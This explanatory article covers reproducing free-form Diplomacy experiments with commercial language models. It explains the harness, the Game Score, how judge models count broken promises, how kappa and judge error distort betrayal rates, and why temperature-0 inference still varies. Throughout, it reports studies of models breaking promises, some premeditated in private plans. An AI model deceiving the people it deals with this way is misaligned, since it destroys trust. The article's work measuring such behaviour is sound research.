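# Reproducibility of free-form Diplomacy experiments with commercial language models

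## How a language-model Diplomacy game works and what reproducing it means

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, set in Europe just before the First World War. Players bargain, then write their moves in secret. The rules don't require them to keep promises, so researchers and hobbyists now use the game to study how large language models (programs that produce text one word or word fragment at a time) form and break alliances. Cicero, a system that Meta presented in 2022, reached human-level play, but Meta had to train it on records of human games and attach a separate planning program. Newer experiments have ordinary commercial models play the game directly, and their results are hard to reproduce. A model's answers vary from run to run, its provider can change it without notice, experimenters edit their instructions between runs, and full games cost enough that most people play only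 a few.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes one such experiment in enough detail to work through and includes the prompts in an appendix. A revised version (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) appeared in the proceedings of AAAI, a large artificial intelligence conference. The project's main product is a harness, a program that turns the board into text, calls the models, passes messages between them and submits their orders.

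### The rules that matter

Each player runs one of seven countries, called powers: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. The map has 34 supply centers, and a power can maintain one army or fleet for each center it owns. Russia starts with four centers and the others with three, which leaves twelve neutral. A power wins when it owns 18 centers at the end of a Fall turn. The surviving players can also agree to a draw.

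Play begins in 1901, and each year has a Spring turn and a Fall turn. A turn opens with public or private negotiation. Under Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008), spoken and written agreements are not binding. Each player then secretly writes one order per unit, and the orders take effect together. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighboring province or support another unit, and a fleet at sea can also convoy an army across the water. Dislodged units then retreat, and after the Fall turn players build or disband units to match the number of supply centers they control. Renegade Game Studios' *Diplomacy Quick Start Rules* allow no negotiation during retreats, builds and disbandments.

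Alliances matter because one power's units can support another's. Every unit has a strength of one, so a lone attacker cannot push out a lone defender, and two equal forces moving to the same province both stay where they were. A unit ordered to support gives up its own move to add one to another unit's strength. An attack that depends on a neighbor's promised support therefore fails if the neighbor orders something else, and the rules do not penalize the neighbor.

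Diplomacy has no dice or cards. According to the Wizards of the Coast rulebook, the "only element of chance" is the draw that assigns the powers before play starts.

### One turn in the harness

An existing open-source game engine written in Python tracks the position and applies the rules. The harness of Duffy and colleagues wraps around this engine and describes the board to the models in words. Alex Duffy, who built the game with Tyler Marques, recalls in *How We Made AI Diplomacy Work* (2025) that the team first gave the models long tables of every territory, unit and possible move. Games froze, and the models issued random orders, many of them illegal. The team then replaced the tables with plain summaries of who held what and which moves mattered. In the published harness, each model gets the positions of all units, the ownership of the centers, the nearest enemy units and capturable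 centers for each of its own units, the orders of earlier turns, and its own goals and notes.

Next, the models negotiate in rounds, with all seven writing messages simultaneously to one power, several or all. The harness limits the number of messages. Players call this free negotiation in natural language "full press"; in "no press" games, nobody sends messages. The full-press harness also prompts each model to summarize the talks in a private diary. The model records what the powers agreed, states what it intends to order and whether it means to honor its agreements, updates its goals, and rates every other power on a five-point scale from Enemy (−2) to Ally (+2).

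The model depends heavily on its diary. The summary prompt includes a warning that the model will not see the full negotiation log when it chooses its orders, so it must pass the key points to its "future self". If the summary omits a promise, the model may break that promise only because it no longer has a record of it. An observer who sees only the board could not distinguish this from a planned betrayal.

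The prompt for orders lists the legal moves and tells the model to give some reasoning, followed by a list of orders that the program can read. Duffy and colleagues set a limit of 30 seconds. If a model takes longer, or returns garbled text or an illegal order, the harness tries again. If that fails, the unit holds or, during negotiation, the power stays silent. This rule matters because illegal orders are common. In their benchmark, the engine rejected between 6% and 14% of orders as invalid, depending on the model.

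Finally, the engine resolves the orders deterministically, so the same orders from the same position always produce the same board. Two games that start alike can therefore diverge only because of the models, the servers that run them, or the harness. A model usually picks its words partly at random. A busy server can delay an answer past the 30-second limit and turn an attack into a hold. The harness adds variation if, for example, it lists simultaneous messages in order of arrival. Drawing seats at random would also add variation, but an experimenter can fix the seats.

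Differences between two runs also spread through the game. If France words one sentence to Italy differently in Spring 1901, the change enters Italy's next prompt, then its reply and diary, and then its orders. The two games then have different boards, and every later prompt differs for all seven players.

### The benchmark protocol

To compare models, Duffy and colleagues always seat the tested model as France. The other six powers run on Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral. Each movement phase has three rounds of negotiation, games stop at the end of 1925, and each tested model plays 20 games. Fixing the seat and the opponents removes two large sources of variation. Devstral-Small has open weights, so anyone can download and keep a copy. A later team can therefore use the same opponents even if the commercial model playing France has changed.

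Tuned prompts produced stronger play, but Duffy and colleagues used simpler baseline prompts for the benchmark, to avoid steering the models and to capture their "out-of-the-box" behavior. However, the baseline prompts they print tell each power to "Expand aggressively" and describe holds as mostly wasted orders. A model that attacks its neighbors is therefore partly following instructions, and a team that drops those lines is running a different experiment.

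The benchmark reduces each game to one number, the Game Score. It adds the year in which the power was last alive (its elimination year, or 1925 if it survived) to the number of supply centers it held at that point. A winner gets a bonus of one point for each year between its victory and 1925. The published formula has no explicit starting point for the years, but the reported averages, which run from about 29 to 41, make sense only if 1900 counts as zero. On that reading:

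- France, eliminated in 1912, scores 12.
- France, alive in 1925 with ten centers, scores 25 + 10 = 35.
- France, winning in 1918 with 18 centers, scores 25 + 18 + 7 = 50.

The score depends mostly on survival. A France that reaches 1925 with a single center scores 26, more than twice what it would get for elimination in 1912. The score also has no term for messages or promises, so a loyal France and a treacherous one can finish with the same number, and any claim about alliances needs a separate measurement.

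A full game, from 1901 to 1925, has 50 movement phases. Seven powers negotiating for three rounds in each phase make 7 × 3 × 50 = 1,050 negotiation calls, and one set of orders per power per phase adds 350, for a total of 1,400. Diary summaries add 350 more calls if the harness requests one from each power per phase, or 1,050 if it requests one after every round. Retreats, builds and retries add further calls, while an eliminated power or an early victory reduces the count. Of the 1,400 negotiation and order calls, the tested model answers 200 and Devstral-Small answers the other 1,200, so most of the text in a benchmark game comes from the opponents.

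### Three meanings of "reproducing" a game

Researchers use "replicability" and "reproducibility" inconsistently. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, 2026) uses "replicability" for getting the same results from the same data, code and model, and "reproducibility" for getting similar findings with the same model on new data. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) adopts the Association for Computing Machinery's definitions, in which "reproducibility" means that a different team gets the same result with the original set-up, and "replicability" means that it does so with a set-up it built itself. Describing the goal is therefore safer than relying on either word. For Diplomacy, the goal could be to replay the identical game, to repeat the protocol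 and get the same statistics, or to reach the same conclusion with another harness or prompt.

**Replaying the identical game.** This means getting every message and every order to come out as before, which is almost impossible over a whole game with a commercial model. If each of the 1,400 calls had a 99.9% chance of returning exactly the same text, only about one game in four would come out identical. At 99% per call, the chance falls below one in a million. However, because the engine is deterministic, anyone who has the saved orders can feed them back in and recover every board position without calling a model. That is enough to check a claim about a single game, such as that France attacked Italy in 1908 after promising not to, but not to show whether France would do so again.

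*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) says that exact reproducibility is hard to achieve but worth approaching, and that any later check depends on reporting the model version, configuration and run date. That seems right for Diplomacy too, although an exact match is the wrong way to judge whether a reproduction succeeded.

**Repeating the protocol.** A team plays fresh games, called replicates, under the same written protocol and compares the statistics. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera argue for judging work with language models this way. Since a model's output is a distribution, a single run is one draw from it, and a replication succeeds when it recovers the same distribution. They study the labeling of political texts, but the reasoning also applies to Diplomacy, with a whole game as the draw. Comparing distributions also means looking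 at more than the average. A France that wins half its games and collapses in the other half plays very differently from one that always finishes in the middle, but the two could have the same mean score.

Angermeir and colleagues applied a similar standard to published software engineering studies. They reran studies several times and counted a reproduction as likely when the originally reported value fell inside the 95% interval of the new results. They began with 18 studies that used OpenAI models and had shared their materials. Thirteen could not be rerun because the materials were incomplete. None of the other five fully reproduced, though two seemed partially reproducible. These were not game experiments, so the failure rate is little direct evidence about Diplomacy. But a Diplomacy experiment has seven players, diaries, retries and default orders to document, so its materials can be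 incomplete in more ways.

**Reaching the same conclusion another way.** The team deliberately changes something that should not matter if the claim is true, such as the wording of the prompts or the harness. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera call this robustness. Existing harnesses already differ considerably. In the public games of *AI Diplomacy*, run by the online publication Every in 2025, each model could send up to five messages per negotiation phase. Softmax's *Cogplomacy*, a 2026 league for language-model players, has one round of messages per turn and lets players attach pledges that the program checks automatically. Its entrants submit different prompts that all run on Anthropic's Claude, whereas Duffy and colleagues hold the prompts fixed and change the model. Anyone testing a claim about another company's model in *Cogplomacy* would first have to set that model up as a player.

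Which of these goals matters depends on the claim. Most published claims about behavior describe tendencies, for example that Kimi-K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, broke 51% of its detected promises in the benchmark of Duffy and colleagues. Establishing such a rate requires repeated games under the same protocol, because one game is not enough and a perfect replay would only return the same promises and betrayals. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera point out that stable statistics can still be wrong. For example, a method that misreads conditional promises in the same way every time will give a steady but incorrect betrayal rate.

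The claim that Kimi-K2 is a treacherous *ally* has to hold beyond games with France, three rounds of talk, six copies of Devstral-Small and a prompt that favors expansion. Changing the prompt's wording alone can greatly change how a model plays. When Duffy and colleagues rewrote their prompts to encourage attacks, the share of hold orders from Mistral-Small, another small model, fell from 58.9% to 24.1%. They list the single seat, the 1925 cut-off, the three rounds and the choice of opponents as limits on how far their results generalize.

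It makes sense to repeat the protocol before trying another harness. If Kimi-K2 broke 51% of its promises in one set of games and 35% under a new harness, the gap might come from the harness or from ordinary variation between sets of games. Only repeated games under one protocol show how large that variation is. If the harness does cause the gap, the original figure still holds for the original set-up, but the general claim about the model's character fails.

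## Stating the claim and scoring betrayal

To test the claim that a model "betrays its allies", researchers must state it as a rate, which requires counting the promises the model made and the promises it broke. Duffy and colleagues publish such rates for four models. The highest is 51.2%, for Kimi-K2 playing France with the baseline prompts against six copies of Devstral-Small in games that stopped at the end of 1925. One GPT-4o judge found the promises in Kimi-K2's messages, and a second decided which were broken by comparing them with the orders of the same phase.

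Changing any part of that statement can change the number. The model version matters, and the published results have a row labeled "Qwen3", which is a family of Alibaba models. The paper lists two builds of the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 among its tested models, and its benchmark scores also include a 30-billion-parameter one, so the name alone is not enough to rerun that row. The power matters because models broke more promises to their immediate neighbors, and France and Turkey have different neighbors. Opponents matter too. In one game that Duffy and colleagues describe, Kimi-K2 as France bullied Italy, played by Devstral-Small. In another, Kimi-K2 as Turkey gave up Constantinople to Russia, played by OpenAI's o3, although its position was still defensible.

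Two studies may not be comparable if they count betrayals in different units. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) covers 24 games between people and Cicero and counts broken commitments per message. People broke a commitment in 1.5% of their messages to other people, and Cicero did so in 0.76% of its messages to people. Many Diplomacy messages promise nothing, and about half of the utterances that the team annotated for a related part of the study contained no intended move. A rate per message will therefore be much lower than a rate per promise, so these figures don't show that the players were more honest than Kimi-K2.

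Wongkamjan and colleagues also offer a strict definition, under which a player breaks a commitment when it says it will take an action and that action is missing from its final orders. Agreeing to another player's proposal counts as committing to it. Suppose Germany agrees with England to move to Sweden, then moves to Denmark to defend against France and does not tell England. Germany has broken a commitment, though it may have meant no harm. Wongkamjan and colleagues still count this as deception, because England may have planned around the promise, but they acknowledge that some broken commitments are honest mistakes. An experimenter can measure broken promises from messages and orders, but needs further evidence about what the player planned to call them lies.

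### How Duffy and colleagues track promises

The tracking covers eight games per model and only the power under test, France. Both judges are instances of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, at a temperature of 0.1. (Temperature controls how far a model departs from its most likely next word, so a low value makes the labels steadier.)

One judge, the finder, receives the messages of a phase and labels each one. It records whether the message contains a promise, how specific the promise is, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. It also assigns one of four types:

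- defense, such as a non-aggression pact
- neutrality, meaning staying out of a conflict
- offense, meaning a coordinated attack
- support for another unit's move

The finder's instructions define promises broadly, including conditional offers, general statements about future cooperation, and phrases that open with "Let's" or "We should", as well as "I will" and "I promise". If France writes "Let's take Munich together" and Germany's enemies all decline, the finder can still record an offensive promise, which France then breaks by staying at home. Under the definition of Wongkamjan and colleagues, a proposal binds the other player only after that player agrees.

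If the finder reports several promises, Duffy and colleagues keep the one with the highest confidence score. They do not say whether they keep one per message or one per phase. Suppose they keep one per phase, and France promises peace to Italy and support to England but honors only one of these promises. France then scores as loyal or disloyal depending on which promise was worded more clearly. They could also keep a promise that France made in the first round of talks and withdrew in the last.

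The other judge, the checker, receives the promise and the orders that follow in the same phase, and marks the promise as kept or broken. Its instructions cover direct violations, indirect ones such as supporting someone else's attack, and failures to act. They also tell the checker to consider whether the player was under severe pressure, but leave unclear whether pressure excuses a breach.

The mean betrayal rates run from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi-K2. In the table below, each cell gives the share of a model's promises that were of that type, followed by the share of those promises that the model broke. The last column is the sum of each betrayal rate in the row times its share.

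| Model | Defense | Neutrality | Offense | Support | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.7% / 18.9% | 41.8% / 10.4% | 25.2% / 59.8% | 18.3% / 65.8% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3 | 7.9% / 34.1% | 48.8% / 25.3% | 25.6% / 62.3% | 17.7% / 74.4% | 44.2% |
| Mistral-Small | 27.8% / 28.7% | 31.9% / 23.2% | 5.4% / 78.1% | 35.0% / 76.0% | 46.2% |
| Kimi-K2 | 13.3% / 49.3% | 30.4% / 29.9% | 47.9% / 61.6% | 8.4% / 71.8% | 51.2% |

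The calculated figure for Kimi-K2 matches the published one. The calculated figure for Gemini is a point lower than the published one, probably because Duffy and colleagues averaged over games, which gives a game with few promises the same weight as a game with many. Either method is defensible, but a team should state which it used.

The ranking depends partly on the kinds of promises the models made. Nearly half of Kimi-K2's promises were offensive, a type that every model broke about 60% of the time or more. Mistral-Small made few offensive promises but broke 78.1% of them. If it had made promises in Kimi-K2's proportions and kept its own rate for each type, its overall rate would have been 54.7%, above Kimi-K2's. The contrast between Kimi-K2 and Gemini depends less on the mix of promises. With Gemini's proportions, Kimi-K2 would still have broken 48.4% of its promises. Most of that contrast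 comes from promises not to attack or interfere, since the two models broke offensive promises at almost the same rate. The data therefore fit the claim "Kimi-K2 breaks non-aggression promises more than twice as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash" better than the broader claim "Kimi-K2 is more treacherous". This comparison doesn't settle whether eight games are enough to support even the narrower claim.

### Mistakes and promises that fall due later

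Duffy and colleagues suggest that models keep promises that demand little of them and break those that limit their freedom. The difficulty of writing valid orders would produce part of the same pattern. France can keep a neutrality promise by doing nothing, and even a hold that the harness inserts after an error will keep it, but France has to write a valid order to keep a promise of support. The harness makes this harder than necessary because its list of possible orders includes supports for a power's own units but not for other powers' units, so the model has to work those out from the map.

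Invalid orders also count against a model. If promised orders fail at the benchmark's rate of 6% to 14% and retries do not repair them, a perfectly loyal model would break the same share of promises that depend on one order, and 12% to 26% of promises of a joint attack that needs two valid orders. Error rates for supporting a foreign unit may well be higher than average. These errors alone cannot explain betrayal rates of 60% to 78%, but they could explain a good part of the gap between support and neutrality. An easy remedy is to put promises whose orders the harness rejected, timed out or replaced in a separate category and report the betrayal rate with and without them.

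The checker also makes timing errors because it looks only at the orders of the phase in which France made the promise. If France says in Spring 1903 that it will support Germany into Belgium in the fall, the spring orders will not contain that support. The checker may call the promise broken because France did not act, or kept because nothing contradicts it, but either label is premature. The checker can also miss violations of a non-aggression pact. If France honors the pact in the spring and attacks the following year, the checker records no betrayal unless France repeated the promise just before the attack.

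That is roughly what happens in the longest example of betrayal that Duffy and colleagues describe. In Fall 1906, Kimi-K2, playing France, demanded that Italy pull back two armies and offered talks on a demilitarized zone in exchange. Italy complied, but France invaded three movement phases later, in Spring 1908. A score that compares messages with orders in the same phase would miss this betrayal unless France had renewed its assurances that spring. Recording a due date with each promise fixes both cases. The scorer then checks a promise of support in the season it names, and keeps a non-aggression pact open until one side breaks it or openly withdraws.

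### What a kappa of 0.5 means

Duffy and colleagues tested their judge by having GPT-4o label 50 messages at three temperatures (0.1, 0.3 and 0.6). The labels agreed 84% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.5, which they treat as validation.

Kappa measures how much better two raters agree than they would by chance. If *A* is the observed agreement and *C* is the agreement expected by chance, then

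kappa = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. An observed agreement of 0.84 and a kappa of 0.5 give a chance agreement of *C* = 0.68. Two raters who both use one label with frequency *q* and the other with frequency 1 − *q* agree by chance with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which equals 0.68 when *q* is 0.8 or 0.2. If both raters have the same label frequencies, the published figures imply a split of roughly 80/20 between the labels.

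On 50 messages, that means each run gave the common label to about 40 and the rare label to about 10. Two runs of the same judge would agree on the common label for 36 messages and on the rare label for 6, and disagree on 8. If promises were the rare label, each run would find ten promises but share only six with the other, so the two would calculate betrayal rates from partly different sets. If promises were the common label, the runs would share 36 of 40, and the problem would be much smaller. Duffy and colleagues do not report which label was more common.

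Kappa also tends to fall when one label dominates. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses Gwet's AC1, whose estimate of chance agreement depends less on how common each label is. For an 80/20 split and 84% agreement, AC1 is about 0.76. The raw agreement, kappa and split are much more informative together than any one of them is alone.

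These statistics cannot show that the labels are right, because all three sets came from the same model. If GPT-4o always takes "Let's" for a promise, it will do so at every temperature, and kappa could be 1 even if the betrayal rate were badly wrong. The check covers the labeling of messages, so it seems to test only the finder and not the checker's verdicts of kept or broken.

### How judge errors distort a betrayal rate

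Two numbers describe a judge's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of truly broken promises that it marks as broken, and specificity is the share of truly kept promises that it marks as kept. If *p* is the true betrayal rate, then

observed rate = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity).

Suppose the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9. A model that breaks 30% of its promises will appear to break 0.27 + 0.07 = 34%, while one that breaks 50% will appear to break 0.45 + 0.05 = 50%, so a true gap of 20 points shrinks to 16. In general, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1. The direction of the error depends on the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) finds that a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 overstates every true rate below 75% and understates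 every rate above it.

Anyone who knows the two accuracies can reverse the formula:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to 1978 work on estimating prevalence with imperfect tests. If GPT-4o had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, the correction would change Gemini's rate from 35.2% to 31.5% and Kimi-K2's from 51.2% to 51.5%. Nobody knows whether 0.9 is right, but the results by promise type give one clue. Apart from sampling noise, a judge that is better than chance cannot report a rate below its false-positive rate. Gemini's observed rate for neutrality promises was 10.4%, so the judge's specificity for that type was probably at least about 0.9. Support and offensive promises provide no such bound, and they are the types where the judge must decide whether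 an order missing from the list counts as a failure to act.

Measuring the two accuracies requires promises that people have labeled. In one example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labeled items bring the confidence interval below ten points. Their formula gives a similar result for a case closer to Diplomacy, where the judge scores 0.9 on both measures, the observed rate is 50%, and people have labeled 100 kept and 100 broken promises. The labels alone then add an uncertainty of about five points either way, which more games do not reduce.

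*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that calibrating the judge on one set of human labels for every model can bias comparisons, and that correction magnifies this bias more when the judge is weaker. Suppose two models each break 40% of their promises, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 for both. Its specificity is 0.9 for the first model but 0.8 for the second, perhaps because the second writes in vague diplomatic language. The observed rates are 42% and 48%. Correcting both with a specificity of 0.9 gives 40% and 47.5%, so the false gap grows from 6 points to 7.5. The human labels should therefore include promises from each model and of each type.

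The judge can change over time as well. Duffy and colleagues identify theirs only as "gpt-4o", though they give version dates for some of the players. If an update lowered the judge's sensitivity from 0.9 to 0.8 and its specificity stayed at 0.9, the measured betrayal rate of a model that breaks half its promises would drop from 50% to 45% with no change in how it plays. A team that has kept its messages, orders and human labels can have the judge score the labeled set again before each new batch of games, and rescore the old games if the judge's scores have changed.

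### Measures checked against human labels

The detector of Wongkamjan and colleagues is the published system closest to a promise tracker checked by humans. It uses a trained parser to translate each message into a formal description of the intended move and a program to compare that move with the final orders, rather than a chat model as judge. On about 4,800 sampled messages, about half of the broken commitments it flagged were real (precision 0.51), and it caught 71% of the real ones (recall 0.71). It looks back only one message and cannot handle agreements without a specific move, such as an alliance against Austria. With about half of its alarms false, it is poor for judging a single exchange, but its error rates are known, while the equivalent figures for GPT-4o are missing.

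Part of this design is worth copying. A language model can turn "I'll back you into Sweden" into a specific order, and ordinary code can then look for that order in the order list. This removes the checker's judgment for every promise that names a move, but vague promises still need a judge.

Li and colleagues tested model judges on Diplomacy messages more carefully, though on a different question. The judges looked for eight negotiation tactics, including apologies, compliments, reasoning and talk about moves. Three experts, all co-authors, labeled 128 messages from games between people, with an average agreement (AC1) of 0.678. Three language models then labeled the same messages with four kinds of prompt. The models did badly with a bare prompt. Written definitions helped, and adding examples helped most. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weights model, came closest to the experts on average. Apologies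 and compliments were easy to label, while messages about game moves, the tactic most like a promise, were of medium difficulty.

This does not validate any betrayal rate, since keeping a promise is not one of the eight tactics. It does suggest that a judge's prompt needs as much testing as the choice of judge, and that a small model the team can store may be good enough. If three experts on the game disagree about how to classify a message, the definition also limits how accurate any judge can be.

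Existing human labels can help only a little. The *Diplomacy* dataset for deception detection has 17,289 messages from 12 games, and both sender and receiver labeled whether each message was deceptive. These labels don't show whether a promise was broken, because a sender can lie without promising anything, or promise sincerely and then change plans. None of this work includes human judgments of kept and broken promises in games between language models, so a team has to produce its own.

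### Recording the plan, the announcement and the action

Orders show what a power did and messages show what it told others, but neither shows whether it meant to keep its word when it gave it. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2026) collects that information separately. In each round, every player writes a private plan with its intended action, makes a public announcement, and then privately chooses its real action. A player breaks its commitment if the action differs from the announcement. The breach counts as premeditated if the announcement also differed from the plan and the action followed the plan. Because players choose from a fixed list of actions or numbers, a program can compare the three records without a judge.

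The experiment ran GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 in six classic games, with five players and ten rounds. Each of the 126 combinations of game and players had 20 independent trials, for a total of about 126,000 observations. When all five players ran on the same model, the rate of broken commitments depended heavily on the game. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its commitments in the Diner's Dilemma, where players split a restaurant bill equally and each is tempted to order the expensive dish. It broke 15.3% in Weakest Link, where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort. Claude ranged from 0% to 61.9%, and Llama from 10.2% to 98.6%. (The paper's conclusion gives 0% to 98.6% as the range for "the same model", but the 0% is Claude's and the 98.6% is Llama's.) Because the rates vary this much between games, one rate from one board game is weak evidence of a model's general character.

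In the games with the most broken commitments, more than 90% of the breaches already appeared in the private plan. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one player must make a sacrifice or everyone loses. Only 4.5% of its breaches in that game were premeditated. Breach rates also changed between rounds. Claude broke every commitment in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma and 6% in the second, so a one-round study would have led to a very different conclusion from a ten-round one.

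The Diner's Dilemma also shows why a broken promise is not always a betrayal. Llama broke 98.4% of its commitments there, about the same share as GPT-5.2. But the GPT-5.2 players ordered the expensive dish, while the Llama players announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which left all five better off. Similarly, if France threatens to enter Burgundy in Diplomacy and then stays out, it has broken its word, but Germany benefits. A count of betrayals should therefore include only breaches that hurt the power that received the promise, for example by making it lose a center or making its attack fail.

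The diaries in Duffy and colleagues' harness already hold part of this record, but each model writes its diary after the talks, so the diary cannot show whether France made the promise insincerely or changed its mind later. Wongkamjan and colleagues solved this with human players by collecting their planned moves before negotiation began. Doing the same in a language-model game takes one more call per power in each movement phase, which adds 350 calls for a full game, or 50 if only France is studied.

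The extra call costs money, and writing down a plan may change how the model plays, so games with plans are not replicates of games without them. Shi and colleagues also return the private plan to the model when it chooses its action, which probably makes the action more likely to match the plan. They measure self-reported premeditation, and they warn that the plan is itself generated text and may not reflect the process that produced the action.

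The reasoning given with the orders can also help score betrayal. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), a companion study of nine models in one-shot games, used a model judge to score 20,428 broken announcements on a five-point scale of awareness. The lowest score means the reasoning never mentions the announcement, a 4 means it contains words such as "lie" or "betray", and a 5 means it includes considerations such as whether others can observe the breach. In Diplomacy, the same scale could distinguish a France that weighed its promise and decided to break it from a France whose diary no longer contained the promise. The scores would come from another model judge and would need their own human labels.

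## Sampling temperature, seeds and why identical runs differ

Even with a perfect judge, two sets of games under the same protocol would show different betrayal rates, because language models play differently each time. Much of this variation comes from how models sample words, and an experimenter can control only part of it.

### How a model picks its next token

A language model writes one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit, for how well that token continues the text so far. The server converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

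Temperature enters when the server converts the scores. If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, the probability of that token is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*),

where the sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. Suppose France is writing to Germany, "My army in Paris will move to", and only three continuations have a real chance.

| Next word | Score | Probability at *T* = 1 | Probability at *T* = 0.3 |
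|---|---|---|---|
| Burgundy | 2.0 | 57.4% | 84.0% |
| Picardy | 1.5 | 34.8% | 15.9% |
| Gascony | 0.0 | 7.8% | 0.1% |

A lower temperature stretches the gaps between the scores but does not change their order. As *T* approaches 0, the probability of Burgundy approaches 100%. The formula does not work at 0, so at that setting servers take the top-scoring token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

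Setting every model to the same temperature, such as 0.7, makes a protocol easy to describe but doesn't make the models equally random. If one model's scores were all twice as large as another's, it would need a temperature of 2 to match the other's behavior at 1.

A seed fixes the sequence of random draws used in sampling. In the example at *T* = 1, the server could draw a number between 0 and 1 and write Burgundy if it is below 0.574, Picardy if it is between 0.574 and 0.922, and Gascony otherwise. In theory, either greedy decoding or a fixed seed should repeat a reply exactly. But both methods need the scores to be identical in the two runs, and on a shared server they often are not.

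### Why temperature 0 still gives different answers

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so they round after each addition. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 23.4 comes out as 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. The order of the additions can therefore affect the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports a test in which adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different totals.

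A model's scores come from a huge number of such additions. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, disputes many engineers' view that the variation comes mainly from graphics processors (GPUs), which do thousands of calculations at once and might add up the results in whatever order they finish. Its researchers ran the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one GPU and got identical numbers each time. The calculations that produce a model's reply almost never add numbers in order of arrival.

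Identical runs differ mainly because the number of requests from other customers varies. To use its hardware efficiently, a server processes requests from several users in one batch. The size of the batch affects how the software divides long sums among the processor's cores, which changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. If a harness sends the same prompt for Italy's orders at a busy moment and again at a quiet one, the model may calculate slightly different scores. No text leaks from one customer to another, because only the size of the batch matters. Thinking Machines Lab notes that servers without GPUs have the same problem.

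These rounding differences are tiny and usually don't change the output. But when two tokens have almost the same score, a small difference can swap their order. The model then writes a different word, and every later word depends on it. Rounding can also change the word at a higher temperature with a fixed seed, if the random draw falls very close to the boundary between two options, such as Burgundy and Picardy.

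Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect on Qwen3-235B, apparently the same July 2025 build that Duffy and colleagues also tested. The researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and had the model write 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". Most of the answers must therefore have diverged later.

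If no single answer accounts for more than 7.8% of the runs, two runs picked at random will produce identical text less than 8% of the time. Diplomacy messages are often much shorter than 1,000 tokens, so more of them should match, but models also write diaries and reasoning before their orders, which makes the runs more likely to differ.

According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version can also significantly change replies. The effect is especially strong in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, because a small early difference can change the rest of the chain. Reasoning models now play many of the seats in Diplomacy experiments.

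Thinking Machines Lab also tested a fix, rewriting the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, software adding 1,000 values usually splits them into a number of pieces that depends on how many cores are free. The new kernels always split them into pieces of 256, with a remainder of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers to the Feynman prompt were identical.

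The deterministic method was slower. In a separate test with a small model on one GPU, the standard software finished 1,000 short replies in 26 seconds, while the first deterministic version took 55 seconds and one with an improved kernel took 42. A research team can tolerate runs that take about 1.6 times as long, but a commercial provider would face that slowdown across all its traffic.

### What the providers promise

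Providers promise less reproducibility than many experimenters assume. In mid-2026, OpenAI warned in *Advanced usage* that its Chat Completions interface is non-deterministic by default and offered "some control" through a seed and a "system fingerprint". The fingerprint is a code, returned with each reply, that identifies the combination of model weights, infrastructure and settings that produced it. OpenAI advises developers who want "mostly deterministic" replies to keep the seed and all other settings the same and to check the fingerprint. The fingerprint changes when OpenAI updates the numerical configuration of its servers or when the developer changes the request settings.

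Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its own cloud, warns that replies often vary even when the seed and fingerprint are the same. In its example, three requests with seed 42 for a story about the beginning of the universe gave similar but not identical results. Two of the stories share a sentence about a tiny point of light and then continue differently.

OpenAI may also be phasing out the seed. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user reported that the company had marked the setting as deprecated in Chat Completions and did not offer it in the Responses interface. A seed still removes most of the sampling noise when the model's probabilities barely change between runs. Another user overstated the problem by calling the seed a false promise and arguing that fixing the random draws is pointless when the probabilities change.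 Even so, an experimenter should not design a study around a setting that may disappear before anyone tries to repeat the work.

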